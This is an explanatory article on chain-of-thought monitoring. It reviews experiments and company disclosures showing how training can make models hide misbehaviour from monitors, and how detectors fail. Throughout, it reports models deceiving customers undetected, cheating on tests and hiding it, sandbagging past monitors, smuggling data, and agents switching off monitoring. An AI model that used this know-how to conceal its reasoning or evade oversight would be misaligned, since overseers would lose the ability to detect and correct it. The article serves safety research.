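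Redwood concludes that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern the accident had raised about deploying these models. It puts the chance that the models learned to suppress talk of power-seeking or something similar at perhaps 3%. Even if they did, a monitor would probably still detect a harmful action, because the model would still reason about how to carry it out, but the developers would lose evidence about the model's motives. These conclusions depend on trusting OpenAI to report its results fairly, and Redwood says the post would not convince a reader who assumed otherwise.

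Anthropic made a similar mistake on a larger scale. In its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says that a technical error let reward code read the chain of thought in about 8% of the model's reinforcement learning episodes. In some cases this code included preference models, which score responses by how much people would like them. The error affected training environments for computer use through a graphical interface, office tasks, and a small set of science and mathematics problems. It also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

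Anthropic does not know whether the error changed how Mythos Preview reasons. One result suggests it may have. In SHADE-Arena, a test in which an agent has to complete a secret side task without a monitor noticing, the model succeeded in about 3.8% of runs with long chains of thought, compared with about 0% for earlier models. But Opus 4.6, one of those earlier models, had the same error in its training, and Mythos Preview is generally more capable, so the comparison doesn't show whether the error caused the difference. On a second test of this kind, Mythos Preview did about as well as Anthropic's previous models.

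Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists two other incidents at Anthropic. Graders had seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic had not decided clearly whether to prevent it. A separate error exposed less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. In December 2025, between the two releases, Anthropic (2025) added a paragraph to the Claude Opus 4.5 system card saying that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought, so a stated policy evidently doesn't prevent the error.

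Redwood argues that somebody could have found the large error in a few hours by reading the exact input to the reward code for 100 random episodes. If a share $s$ of episodes is exposed, the chance that at least one of them is in the sample is

$$1 - (1 - s)^{100}$$

which is 99.98% for Anthropic's 8%, 78% for OpenAI's 1.5%, and only 1% for the error that affected 0.01% of samples. The reader would also need to know that exposed reasoning was a fault. From outside a company, nobody can make this check at all. The same Redwood article praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training, before OpenAI's disclosure showed that it had not fully succeeded.

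### Rewards on outputs that change the reasoning

Spillover can occur even if every grader sees only what it should. In the training update described earlier, the number $A_i$ multiplies the probability of the whole attempt. If the attempt consists of a chain of thought $c_i$ and an output $o_i$, the update splits into two parts:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_i A_i \Big(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c_i \mid q) + \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid c_i, q)\Big)\right]$$

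Even when the grader computes the reward from the output $o_i$ alone, training still changes the reasoning, because it makes the model more likely to write whatever reasoning tends to come before a well-rewarded output.

Suppose a model cheats on a task and then writes a summary for the user, and a grader subtracts $\lambda$ from the reward if the summary admits the cheating. A model that has discussed the cheat in its reasoning is more likely to mention it in the summary. If the summary admits the cheat with probability $p_{\text{open}}$ after open reasoning and $p_{\text{silent}}$ after reasoning that leaves the cheat out, then open reasoning costs the model, on average,

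$$\lambda\,(p_{\text{open}} - p_{\text{silent}})$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has an 80% chance of receiving a penalty of 1 if it reasons openly and a 10% chance if it doesn't. The developer has in effect imposed an average penalty of 0.7 on open reasoning, although the grader never read any of the reasoning.

Another reason for spillover is that the same weights produce both the reasoning and the output, so a model that learns to avoid a subject in its summaries may come to avoid it everywhere. Drori and colleagues, who demonstrated spillover in 2025, proposed both explanations. A developer could remove the first effect by applying the summary's penalty only to the summary's tokens, but the reasoning and the summary would still share weights.

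Drori and colleagues measured obfuscation on the tasks the models had trained on. In *Chain-of-thought obfuscation learned from output supervision can generalise to unseen tasks*, Mitrani Hadida and colleagues (2026) tested whether it also appears on other tasks. They trained two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, on multiple-choice questions that came with leaked information, such as a grader's scores for the answers or the user's own opinion. They instructed the models to ignore this information, but the reward favoured using it. Each run trained on three of four such question sets, along with 800 ordinary questions, and kept the fourth for testing. They also used a further test set that no run trained on, in which users held dangerous medical beliefs.

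In some runs, a language model penalised any chain of thought that revealed use of the leaked information. The trained models then cheated on the training tasks almost as often as they could, and a monitor flagged almost none of their reasoning. This result agrees with the OpenAI experiment by Baker and colleagues. The models also kept cheating on the held-out questions and the medical ones, and detection stayed near zero.

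In other runs, the penalty applied only to the summary shown to the user, not to the chain of thought. The models still cheated on unseen tasks and left the cheating out of their reasoning. In one medical case, the model pretended to be unsure about basic first aid for burns, then chose essential oils, the answer the user favoured. In other cases, the reasoning consisted of empty remarks about the question's wording, or looked normal but omitted what had decided the answer.

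These results show that spillover can reach new tasks, but not how often it does, because the published curves are the clearest examples from four runs. The penalty on summaries was stricter than the one on reasoning, so comparing the two kinds of run doesn't show which pressure is worse. When the researchers rewrote the test questions so that the leaked information appeared in ordinary prose, obfuscation from penalised reasoning carried over less strongly, and for Qwen3-8B it didn't carry over to the questions about users' opinions. The models could cheat on these tasks without any written reasoning, so hiding their reasoning didn't hurt their performance.

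As described earlier, Yan and Hewitt's monitor missed most of the cheating even though nothing in the reward favoured concealment. In one task, the prompt set a word limit and the reward favoured exceeding it. The trained models wrote up to three times the limit, although in their chains of thought they mostly planned to stay within it. Across all tasks, models trained on a faulty reward showed the unwanted behaviour in 87% of cases on average, compared with 5% for models trained on a correct one.

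This differs from the spillover in the penalty experiments. Here the outputs changed but the reasoning did not change to match, probably because the models reasoned mainly about what was in the prompt. When Yan and Hewitt added a description of the actual reward to the prompts during training, the models began to discuss it, and monitorability improved by 24 or 42 percentage points, depending on the measure.

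Nearly all commercial models are trained with rewards for their outputs, but nobody has measured spillover well in one. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview sometimes writes text resembling its private reasoning in replies to users. Rewards that make the replies more pleasant may therefore also make the reasoning more pleasant and less likely to reveal secrets. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood guesses that this overlap matters more than the accidental grading. He thinks Anthropic's models put much less of their thinking into their chains of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training optimises the reasoning indirectly. His guess is informed, but he offers no experiment to support it.

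### Habits inherited from earlier models

Developers often begin teaching a new model to reason by fine-tuning it on transcripts from older models. This is similar to retraining on deployment records, except that the transcripts don't have to come from real users. The new model learns to reproduce each whole transcript, including the chain of thought. If the older model tended to leave certain things out of its reasoning, the new one may learn to leave them out too.

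Anthropic says that it fine-tuned Mythos Preview on reasoning transcripts from earlier Claude models early in training. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. OpenAI also sometimes fine-tunes models on the outputs of previous ones, according to Redwood.

Anthropic also discloses that some of the transcripts from earlier models went through filters that could read the chain of thought. Such a filter removes transcripts in which the model states a bad intention and keeps those in which it acts on the same intention silently. As in the two-round filtering example, the remaining misbehaviour is the kind the filter can't recognise. Anthropic lists this as one of two exceptions to its rule against training on monitors that read reasoning; the other is the technical error.

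Whether concealment passes from one generation of models to the next is still conjecture. Both of Redwood's articles say only that later models could inherit it. How much would remain depends heavily on how much each generation retains. After four generations, about 6% would be left if each retained half, and about 66% if each retained 90%. Nobody at either company has published a retention rate, and later reinforcement learning might erase the concealment or strengthen it.

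The closest measurement comes from a study of writing style, *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (Yong, Arnav and colleagues, 2026). The researchers took 15,000 mathematics problems that gpt-oss-20b had solved correctly and had GPT-5.5 rewrite each chain of thought in the voice of a different character, keeping the final answer. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on the rewrites. None of the examples involved misbehaviour or evading a monitor.

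The researchers then gave the model a main task together with a covert side task and had a monitor read its reasoning. They scored monitorability as

$$\text{g-mean}^2 = \text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false positive rate})$$

and counted only the runs in which the model completed the side task when they measured recall. The score was 0.94 for the original model and 0.68 for the fine-tuned one. They had set the monitor's threshold to give a false positive rate of about 5%, so these scores correspond to a recall of roughly 99% and 72%. With an instruction to hide the side task, the fine-tuned model's score fell to 0.22, whereas the original model's changed little.

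The effect was smaller when the side task was hard. On physics questions that the fine-tuned model could answer without written reasoning, its score was 0.16 below the original's, but on questions that required such reasoning the gap was only 0.07. Yong and colleagues found something similar with Kimi-K2.6, a much larger model, working as an agent. In one run, it secretly set up automatic deletion of emails while its reasoning dealt only with the main task. But on longer jobs, its score came close to 1 unless the researchers told it to hide the side task.

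This experiment matters for inheritance because it shows that fine-tuning on another model's reasoning can make a monitor less effective. But the original chains of thought came from a model that was easy to monitor, so there was no habit of concealment to pass on. Yong and colleagues attribute the loss of monitorability to a general ability to control what appears in the reasoning, but they did not identify the mechanism behind it. Instructing the fine-tuned model to be more open restored much of the lost monitorability, which suggests that it could still disclose the side task but had become less inclined to. To test inheritance directly, researchers would need to fine-tune identical models on transcripts from two teachers, one that conceals its misbehaviour and one that admits it, and compare how well the same monitor works on each.

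### Training text that describes monitoring

A model can also learn about a detector from its pretraining data, which may include research papers, news reports and companies' descriptions of their monitors. In 2026, Haskins, Chughtai and Engels tested whether such text could make a model hide its reasoning. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which teaches a model facts by training it on invented documents.

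Researchers first trained each model on documents that taught it an unwanted behaviour, such as hiding known product defects from customers. They then made two copies of each model, and trained one on more documents of the same kind and the other on documents about a monitor that reads models' chains of thought for signs of this behaviour and has a model shut down if it finds any. Both copies were trained on the same total number of documents, none of which contained an example chain of thought.

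In all eight models the researchers tested, the copy that had read about the monitor deceived customers without being caught more often than the other. For gpt-oss-120b, undetected deception rose from 3.1% to 50.9% of the cases in which the product had a defect. The responses also show how much the monitor's recall fell:

| Documents in the second stage | Deceptive and detected | Deceptive and undetected | Monitor's recall |
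|---|---|---|---|
| More about the behaviour | 44.7% | 1.7% | 96% |
| About the monitor | 12.0% | 25.7% | 32% |

The first two columns are shares of all responses, including those about products without a defect, and the recall is calculated from them. The model that had read about the monitor deceived customers somewhat less often overall, but the monitor missed about two thirds of its deception.

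This model must still have been using its chain of thought to help it deceive customers. With reasoning, it deceived them without detection in 25.7% of responses. When Haskins and colleagues switched the reasoning off, it deceived them in only 16.6%. Its chains of thought were mostly general deliberation about what to tell the customer. Another language model judged that 38.4% of them could only have been written if there was a defect, compared with 93.8% for the copy that had not read about the monitor.

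The model hid much less in a harder task, where it had to write a complete command to steal login credentials. Detection fell by 7.4% on the turns when it carried out the theft, and by 22.5% on the other turns, where it had no need to mention the theft. As in the experiment by Yong and colleagues, the model could more easily leave out remarks that served no purpose than reasoning it needed.

Among the eight models, those better at following instructions about the form of their reasoning were also better at hiding their deception (a correlation of 0.80). With only eight models, this could reflect some other difference between them. But when Yong and colleagues trained that ability directly, monitorability fell, which makes a causal link more plausible.

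Haskins and colleagues then used reinforcement learning on gpt-oss-120b. The model worked on programming problems in which it could cheat by rewriting the tests, and a monitor subtracted 0.5 from the reward whenever its reasoning mentioned doing so. On average over five random seeds, models that had read documents about this monitor learned to cheat undetected about 40% faster than the control models, although both started at similar rates. Because the monitor was part of the reward, these runs don't show that the documents alone would cause undetected cheating during reinforcement learning. They suggest that the documents make a model quicker to exploit a mistake such as an exposed grader.

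Researchers elsewhere have reproduced the main effect. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) applied the same recipe to gpt-oss-120b and tested the resulting model on 200 new scenarios. When there was a defect, the model explicitly denied it in 55.6% of cases, and their monitor caught 39.5% of these denials. The original model had denied defects in only 0.7% of cases.

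They also reversed most of the damage by rewarding chains of thought that were informative about the output. For each prompt, the model made $n$ attempts, each with its own chain of thought and output. Let $p_{ik}$ be the probability that the model gives to output $i$ after reading chain of thought $k$, let $\bar{p}_i$ be the average of $p_{ik}$ over all $n$ chains of thought, and let $T_i$ be the number of tokens in output $i$. Attempt $i$ then earned

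$$r_i = \frac{1}{T_i}\,\log\frac{p_{ii}}{\bar{p}_i}$$

The reward's first term is high when the output is much more probable after its own chain of thought than after the other chains of thought. A second term discouraged the model from changing which outputs follow a given chain of thought, to make it harder to invent a private code. After 700 steps, denials had fallen to 24.5% and the monitor caught 93.1% of them. The reward uses no monitor, so the model doesn't learn from it what to evade. In a comment on his own work, Haskins reports a much weaker recovery from mixing in ordinary educational documents, which raised detection by about 9 to 10% after a drop of 31 to 47%.

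The main weakness of this evidence is how much the models were exposed to information about the monitor. A model that trains on a concentrated set of documents about one monitor, including a threat of shutdown, learns about it far more thoroughly than a model that comes across a few papers among trillions of words. Haskins and colleagues say their results show that the effect is possible, not that it is likely in current models. They also can't tell whether the models reasoned from what they had read or just learned to avoid certain subjects. One reader of their post suggested that the models were applying their instructions about confidential information to a channel they now believed outsiders could read. Under all three explanations, the signs the monitor relies on are missing.

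### Comparing the four routes

The table lists the routes in order of how strong the evidence is that each could weaken a detector in commercial training, strongest first.

| Route | Evidence from commercial training | Evidence of harm to detection | How a developer could notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graders that see the reasoning | Occurred at OpenAI and Anthropic | Strong in experiments; no clear harm in the affected commercial models | Read the exact input to the reward code |
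| Spillover | Rewards on outputs are standard practice | Obfuscation on unseen tasks, in small models | Measure recall on misbehaviour identified without the detector |
| Text about monitoring | Amount of exposure unknown | Eight models with controls, and one reproduction, all with artificially heavy exposure | Search the training text |
| Inheritance | Both companies reuse older models' transcripts | Indirect | Trace the origin of the transcripts and test the older models |

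Spillover ranks above text about monitoring here because nearly every commercial model is trained with rewards on outputs, which cause spillover, while nobody knows whether ordinary pretraining data contains enough about monitoring to have an effect. The opposite order would also be reasonable, since the experiments on text are better. They cover more and larger models and compare each with a control.

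Ranking them by ease of detection gives a different order. Exposed graders are the easiest to find, because the fault is visible in a single input and a program can scan for it. Inheritance comes next, because a developer knows which transcripts went into a model, although the omissions in them are hard to see. Text about monitoring is harder to find among trillions of words, and much of it may describe monitors without naming them. Spillover is the hardest to notice because it comes from a reward on outputs that works as the developer intended, so there is no faulty input or suspicious document to find.

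This difference can distort a developer's priorities. Redwood thinks it very plausible that inheritance and spillover affected OpenAI's models more than the small amount of accidental grading did, and warns companies and activists against focusing too much on preventing accidental grading.

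## Why a detector can fail without being trained against

Keeping a detector's verdicts out of a model's training removes only one cause of failure. The detector may still be used in situations that its developers never tested, which would make premise 4 false. It may have been trained on badly chosen examples, or it may have to monitor a new model that writes down less of its reasoning. It can also be switched off, as happened in October 2026, when OpenAI agents turned off monitoring during routine work.

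### Situations that differ from the tests

A detector's recall is an average over different kinds of misbehaviour. If a share $w_k$ of the misbehaviour is of kind $k$, and the detector catches a fraction $r_k$ of that kind, then

$$r = \sum_k w_k r_k$$

so recall changes whenever the shares change, even if the detector and the model stay the same. Suppose a detector catches 95% of cheats that edit a test file and 20% of cheats that hard-code the expected answers. In the developers' tests, 90% of the cheats are edits, so they measure a recall of 87.5%. The company then makes most test files read-only, edits fall to 10% of the cheats, and recall drops to 27.5%.

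*HACKTRACE* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found differences of this kind in working detectors. Qwen3-8B solved competition programming problems in two environments. In one, it could edit both its program and the test file. In the other, the test file was read-only, so cheating mostly meant writing a program that recognised the test inputs. The researchers calculated AUROC separately for each problem and averaged the results, so a detector couldn't score well just by recognising which problems were easy to exploit.

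One detector used 15 features of the code's structure. It scored 0.988 in the environment where the model could edit the tests and 0.500, exactly chance, in the one where it couldn't. Qwen3-8B itself, prompted to act as a monitor, scored 0.672 in the first environment and 0.995 in the second. A developer who had tested in only one environment could easily have picked the detector that was worse in the other.

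A filter that acts while the model is still writing also receives input unlike its training data if its developers trained it on finished work. Jiang and colleagues applied their detectors to unfinished code without retraining them. Their main activation probe had an AUROC of 0.987 on finished code and 0.949 when the model had written three quarters of its last turn. The AUROC was 0.716 when the tests were read-only and the model had written only a quarter of that turn.

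### Detectors trained on the wrong target

The main finding of Jiang and colleagues concerns the labels from which a detector learns. Let $A$ mean that the final files show a shortcut, such as tampering with the tests or hard-coding outputs. Let $G$ mean that the program passed the visible tests but failed a hidden one. The researchers compared two labels:

$$y_{\text{attempt}} = \mathbf{1}[A], \qquad y_{\text{success}} = \mathbf{1}[A]\,\mathbf{1}[G]$$

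If an agent deletes one failing test but another still fails, this counts as an attempt, not a success. A detector trained on successes therefore learns to treat it like honest work.

The table gives the AUROC of four activation-based detectors in the environment where the model could edit the tests.

| Detector | Trained on attempts, ranking attempts | Trained on successes, ranking attempts | Trained on successes, ranking successes |
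|---|---|---|---|
| Group of linear probes | 0.962 | 0.303 | 0.987 |
| Probe averaging the eight highest token scores | 0.981 | 0.650 | 0.968 |
| Probes on a second reading of the finished files | 0.998 | 0.133 | 0.927 |
| Probe applied after a question about honesty | 0.990 | 0.149 | 0.882 |

The detectors trained on successes were good at detecting successful exploits, though the last column is less certain than the others because 80% of those exploits came from three problems. Three of the four scored far below 0.5 on attempts in general, so they usually rated a shortcut as less suspicious than honest work on the same problem. The training data explain much of this. The model attempted a shortcut 11,003 times in this environment, but only 294 attempts counted as successes, so about 97% had the same label as honest work.

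Nearly all the successes in the training data came from the read-only environment, where cheating looks different, so the detectors might just have learned the wrong kind of cheat. But a similar reversal appeared when the researchers trained detectors only on the environment with editable tests. The reversal was weaker on a second model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, where training on successes gave scores of 0.45 to 0.70 and training on attempts gave 0.84 to 0.995.

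When the tests were read-only, about 79% of attempts succeeded, so the two labels usually agreed and the choice between them mattered much less. The danger is greatest where most attempts fail, which may well be the case for serious misbehaviour in deployment, such as trying to escape from an isolated environment. Developers would want to be warned by those failed attempts.

Using success as the label for cheating is tempting because a program can check it. Baker and colleagues counted cheating in roughly this way, as did Zhou and Tao. A company that builds a detector from its confirmed incidents may make the same mistake, because its incident file is less likely to include failed attempts.

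Another weakness of the examples in HACKTRACE is that the model was following instructions when it cheated. The prompt told it to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", and the read-only version added that recognising the inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. When an earlier prompt said only that the tests were read-only, the model never cheated in 160 attempts. Honest and dishonest attempts came from the same prompts, so the detectors can't have relied on the prompt alone. But a model that has permission to cheat may not process the shortcut as breaking a rule, and a probe trained on its activations might miss a model that cheats without permission.

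### How OpenAI measures monitorability

Developers also have to retest their monitors on each new model. *Monitoring Monitorability* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, December 2025) introduced the method that OpenAI uses to track this.

Comparing a monitor's performance across models is difficult because models misbehave at different rates. The F1 score, a common measure of a classifier, combines precision $P$ and recall $R$ as $2PR/(P+R)$. Suppose a monitor catches 99% of misbehaviour and correctly passes 99% of harmless outputs. Its F1 score is 0.99 on a model that misbehaves half the time, but 0.66 on a model that misbehaves 1% of the time, although the monitor is equally good on both. Guan and colleagues therefore used g-mean², as in the experiment by Yong and colleagues, because it depends only on recall and the false positive rate. The monitor's g-mean² is 0.98 on both models, while a monitor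 that guesses at random gets 0.25.

The researchers also needed to know what the model had done. In some tasks, they included a hint or a user's opinion in one version of a question and left it out of another. If the model's answers differed, they asked the monitor to work out from the model's text whether the hint or opinion had affected them. In other tasks, a mathematics problem could be solved only with one of a few theorems, so the monitor had to find evidence that the model had used one. The researchers also used coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly, so passing the tests proved that the model had cheated.

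Guan and colleagues found that most leading models were fairly, but not perfectly, easy to monitor. Longer chains of thought were generally more informative, and reinforcement learning at the largest scale then in use did not materially reduce monitorability. A smaller model that reasoned for longer could sometimes match a larger one and be much easier to monitor, but it needed more computation in total. They called this extra computation the monitorability tax.

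The paper also listed reasons these results might not last. Developers might reward shorter reasoning to save money, larger models might need less written reasoning, and new designs might not use it at all. OpenAI published most of the test data in April 2026 (Guan, Wang and colleagues, *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*), so outside researchers can repeat much of the measurement.

### Control over the chain of thought

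A model can hide its reasoning from a monitor only if it can control what it writes in its chain of thought. Chen, McCarthy and colleagues built a test of this ability, called CoT-Control, in *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought*. Each of its more than 13,000 tasks combines an ordinary problem with an instruction about the reasoning. A model might have to think through a genetics question without writing "chromosome", or reason only in lowercase letters. A model's controllability score is the share of its chains of thought that follow the instruction.

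The scores were low in March 2026. OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* reports that the current frontier models among the 13 tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives the top of the range as 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The most likely explanation is that OpenAI's range excludes this older model because it was no longer at the frontier.

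Models often noted in their reasoning that they were breaking the instruction, and went on breaking it. Telling them that someone was monitoring them raised the scores only slightly. The models' control over their reasoning weakened as they reasoned for longer and as they were trained. In one small open model, it fell by a factor of more than ten during reinforcement learning. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk to monitoring at the time, but did not know why it was low or whether it would stay low.

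Six months later, it had risen sharply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's new flagship model with the two before it on chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long. GPT-5.5 Thinking followed the instruction in 1.7% of these, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1% and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9%. The comparison covers only this range because long chains are harder to control, which would otherwise give models that reason briefly an advantage. The increase appeared in all three sets of questions and all eight types of instruction that OpenAI reports.

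In one example, the models were told to think about anything except the question. Astra described a sunlit desk and a mug, then gave the correct answer. The two earlier models could not avoid the question. The example shows that Astra can control what it writes before answering, but also that it could answer this question without writing any reasoning.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, ran its own version and found that Astra complied in 93% of cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 48%. Both figures are higher than OpenAI's, so neither set is a general rate of control. But both sets show a large increase from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra.

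Astra may not have been the first model with this ability. Cheng (2026) reports in a forum comment, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro controls its reasoning better than any current model, and that nobody noticed when it came out because CoT-Control did not yet exist. If he is right, the low scores from March were more representative of the models OpenAI had tested than of frontier models as a whole.

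### A monitor with less to read

Astra is also harder to monitor when nobody asks it to hide anything. On Guan and colleagues' evaluations, its g-mean² was lower than GPT-5.6 Sol's at most lengths when the monitor read only the chain of thought. OpenAI attributes most of the difference to Astra's shorter chains of thought, which more often leave out the evidence a monitor needs. Some are empty or nearly empty. On several tasks, the gap closed when OpenAI compared chains of the same, longer length.

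It did not close on two tasks. One measures whether a patient's stated opinion changes the model's answer to a health question, and the other involves destructive actions. In the health task, the opinion shifted Astra's answers, but Astra's reasoning seemed to justify them independently. A smaller problem appeared on the impossible coding tasks, where Astra tended to describe its workaround as ordinary reorganisation of the code. GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was bypassing the constraint.

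A monitor that read only actions and final answers did better on Astra than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Part of this is a real improvement, because Astra's answers to the health questions more often mentioned the patient's opinion. Less reassuringly, the monitor also did better because Astra was worse at hiding confidential figures in a test where both models smuggled them out. Astra used conspicuous blocks of encoded text, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics.

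AISI measured how well Astra solves mathematics problems without written reasoning. It reports the result as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for problems that the model solves 50% of the time. Without a chain of thought, Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, against 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI warns that the figure may be too high if Astra had seen some of the problems in training. But if it is even roughly right, a monitor that reads reasoning now has nothing to read on many tasks that earlier models could solve only by writing out their reasoning.

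Companies that use Astra through OpenAI's programming interface may see even less of the reasoning, since they receive summaries of it. AISI found that up to 80% of these summaries were missing on long simulated cyberattacks. A monitor that depended on them would often have no input, regardless of what the model's own chain of thought contained.

### Why newer models are harder to monitor

OpenAI is fairly confident that direct grading of the chain of thought did not significantly influence Astra. It found that Astra's control over its reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, whereas this control shrank in the small open model tested in March.

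*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Pachocki, 2026), published that November by a team at OpenAI, looked for broader causes. It used controllability and the ability to work without a chain of thought as indirect measures of monitorability. The team found that reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase controllability. The finding about model-generated data is consistent with the experiment by Yong and colleagues, in which fine-tuning on rewritten chains of thought made a model's side tasks harder to detect.

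The ability to work without written reasoning depends more on pretraining and on the model's design. Researchers measure how well a base model predicts text by its perplexity. For a text of $N$ tokens, this is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})\right)$$

where $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability the model gave to each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was on average as uncertain as if it had to choose between ten equally likely tokens. The team found that models with lower perplexity can do more without a chain of thought. draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects further evidence of a strong correlation between the two, and calls on every leading developer to publish both figures.

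This is a problem for monitoring because pretraining is meant to lower perplexity. A company can fix a grader that reads too much, but it's unlikely to give up a better base model. But better base models also tend to be larger and to differ in other ways, so the correlation doesn't show how much of the effect comes from perplexity itself.

Some designs add to the effect. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in 'Astra' Model Sparks Security Concerns* reports that a new technique improved Astra's performance but makes it reveal less of its thinking. According to draganover, the technique is reportedly a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers several times before it writes the next token. Each extra pass does work that an ordinary model might have had to write out. OpenAI says in the system card that it is quite confident design changes do not explain why Astra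 has more control over its reasoning than earlier models. Both accounts can be true because a design can let a model reason silently without making it better at controlling what it writes.

Companies also face financial pressure. Inc. Russia, a business magazine that covered the November study, points out that long chains of thought raise costs and delay answers for companies that handle millions of requests. These companies could pay the monitorability tax by running a smaller model for longer, but customers who want quick, cheap answers give them a reason not to.

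Accidental grading may also contribute at some companies. Cheng quotes Google's safety card for Gemini 4 Argon, which reports that in a small training run with pressure on the reasoning, the share of reward hacks the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

Pachocki and colleagues expect chain-of-thought monitoring to become harder as models grow more intelligent, though they call both of their measures imperfect. The decline may be partly reversible. Anwar and colleagues used a reward for informative reasoning to repair a model that had read about its monitor. The same reward improved monitorability in models that had learned to compress their reasoning or to evade a monitor, and in models that nobody had deliberately made harder to monitor. Anwar and colleagues have not shown that the method works at the scale of a model like Astra.

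### Control is not intent

A model that can control its reasoning does not necessarily intend to conceal anything. In CoT-Control, the model does what a user has openly asked. Inc. Russia reports that in some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control were no better at getting past a monitor. High controllability means that the model might be able to hide something, and low controllability is reassuring only if nothing else has made the reasoning less informative.

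OpenAI tested concealment more directly by instructing Astra to misbehave, in one test by attacking a decoy system. A monitor that read only the chain of thought caught every successful attack when the prompt didn't mention monitoring. When OpenAI added a note that such a monitor was present, without asking Astra to evade it, the monitor caught a substantially smaller share of successful attacks. Astra wrote much less, and in some successful attacks it wrote no reasoning at all. This is the strongest sign in the system card that Astra may hide things without being told to. The evidence is limited because OpenAI had ordered the attack, and because knowing about a monitor had no such effect in a separate test of deliberate underperformance.

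In the attack test, a monitor that could also see the model's actions caught every case. Similarly, in OpenAI's tests of sabotage in a copy of its own code, evasion of a specialised monitor with full access was close to zero. In one of the exceptions, Astra presented a harmful change as a permitted test in the middle of genuine work, and the monitor did not rate it as suspicious enough to flag. A monitor that reads a model's explanations can catch more, but those explanations can also mislead it.

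Astra apparently can't hide reasoning it needs to write down. OpenAI asked it to secretly solve hard mathematics problems while it worked on software, and chose problems it could not solve without a long chain of thought. A monitor with full access detected the mathematics every time. OpenAI therefore thinks the danger lies mainly in misbehaviour that takes little reasoning. That category grows as models become able to do more without writing down their reasoning.

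Deliberate underperformance, or sandbagging, is much harder to catch, because a wrong answer given on purpose looks the same as a mistake. OpenAI told GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra to do badly on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge and to evade detection. A monitor built to find sandbagging in the chain of thought caught nearly 100% of Sol's deliberate errors but less than 11% of Astra's.

The first layer of OpenAI's production monitoring caught almost none of these errors from either model, even when the prompt did not ask for concealment. GPT-5.6 Sol's control over its reasoning can't explain why its errors were missed, since the specialised monitor had found the evidence in the same kind of text. The production monitor was poor at detecting this kind of misbehaviour, much like the detectors in HACKTRACE that had learned from the wrong labels.

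### Tests that the model may recognise

Developers usually respond to such failures by testing more widely, but this only helps if the model behaves in tests as it does in deployment. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, found that Astra mentioned being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest setting, Astra mentioned it in 50.6% of samples. Apollo therefore does not treat Astra's low rate of misbehaviour in its tests as substantial evidence that the model is aligned.

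The same problem affects the measurement of a monitor's recall. OpenAI asked Astra to be either more or less monitorable while it worked on the impossible coding tasks. Astra could make its cheating harder to detect than usual, but not easier. A model with this ability could reason normally whenever it recognised a test and leave things out of its reasoning the rest of the time. The developers would then measure a higher recall than the monitor has in deployment.

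Nobody has shown that Astra does this. OpenAI released it partly because it broke security and safety restrictions less often than GPT-5.6 Sol in the company's own evaluations. OpenAI also says it will not accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. The system card does not specify the limit.

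## Using detector findings to retrain or replace a model

Blocking a bad output does not remove the model's tendency to produce it. If a filter stops a coding agent from faking a test result, the agent may try the same thing on its next task. If developers can trace the problem to a faulty training environment, they can repair the environment. Otherwise, they have to keep the model as it is, replace it, or train it on the cases the detector caught.

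Developers can replace a model without using any gradient from the detector. They can restart the training run, or pick the checkpoint (a copy of the weights saved during training) or training recipe that scores best. But the detector's results still influence which weights the company uses, so these decisions create some detector pressure.

### Discarding a run and starting again

In *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different to training against one*, Matt MacDermott (2025) argues that discarding models that fail a misalignment detector is much safer than training against the detector. In his example, a developer has a list of ideas for training an aligned model (one that behaves as its developers intend), and each idea works 10% of the time. A test passes 90% of aligned models and fails 90% of misaligned ones. The test is easy to circumvent, because a small change to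 the weights of a misaligned model that fails would let it pass while still misaligned.

If the developer penalises failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the aligned share to stay at about 10%, because training will make the small change and leave the model misaligned. If the developer instead runs the test only at the end, throws away any model that fails and starts again with another random idea, Bayes' rule gives the aligned share among models that pass:

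$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.9 + 0.9 \times 0.1} = 50\%$$

The 50% follows from the assumptions, but the 10% is, as MacDermott acknowledges, a guess about how training would behave. He compares the two methods to two ways of finding a French speaker. Someone who stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence will mostly select French speakers, but someone who puts the sentence on a poster and offers a prize for translating it will get people who looked up the answer.

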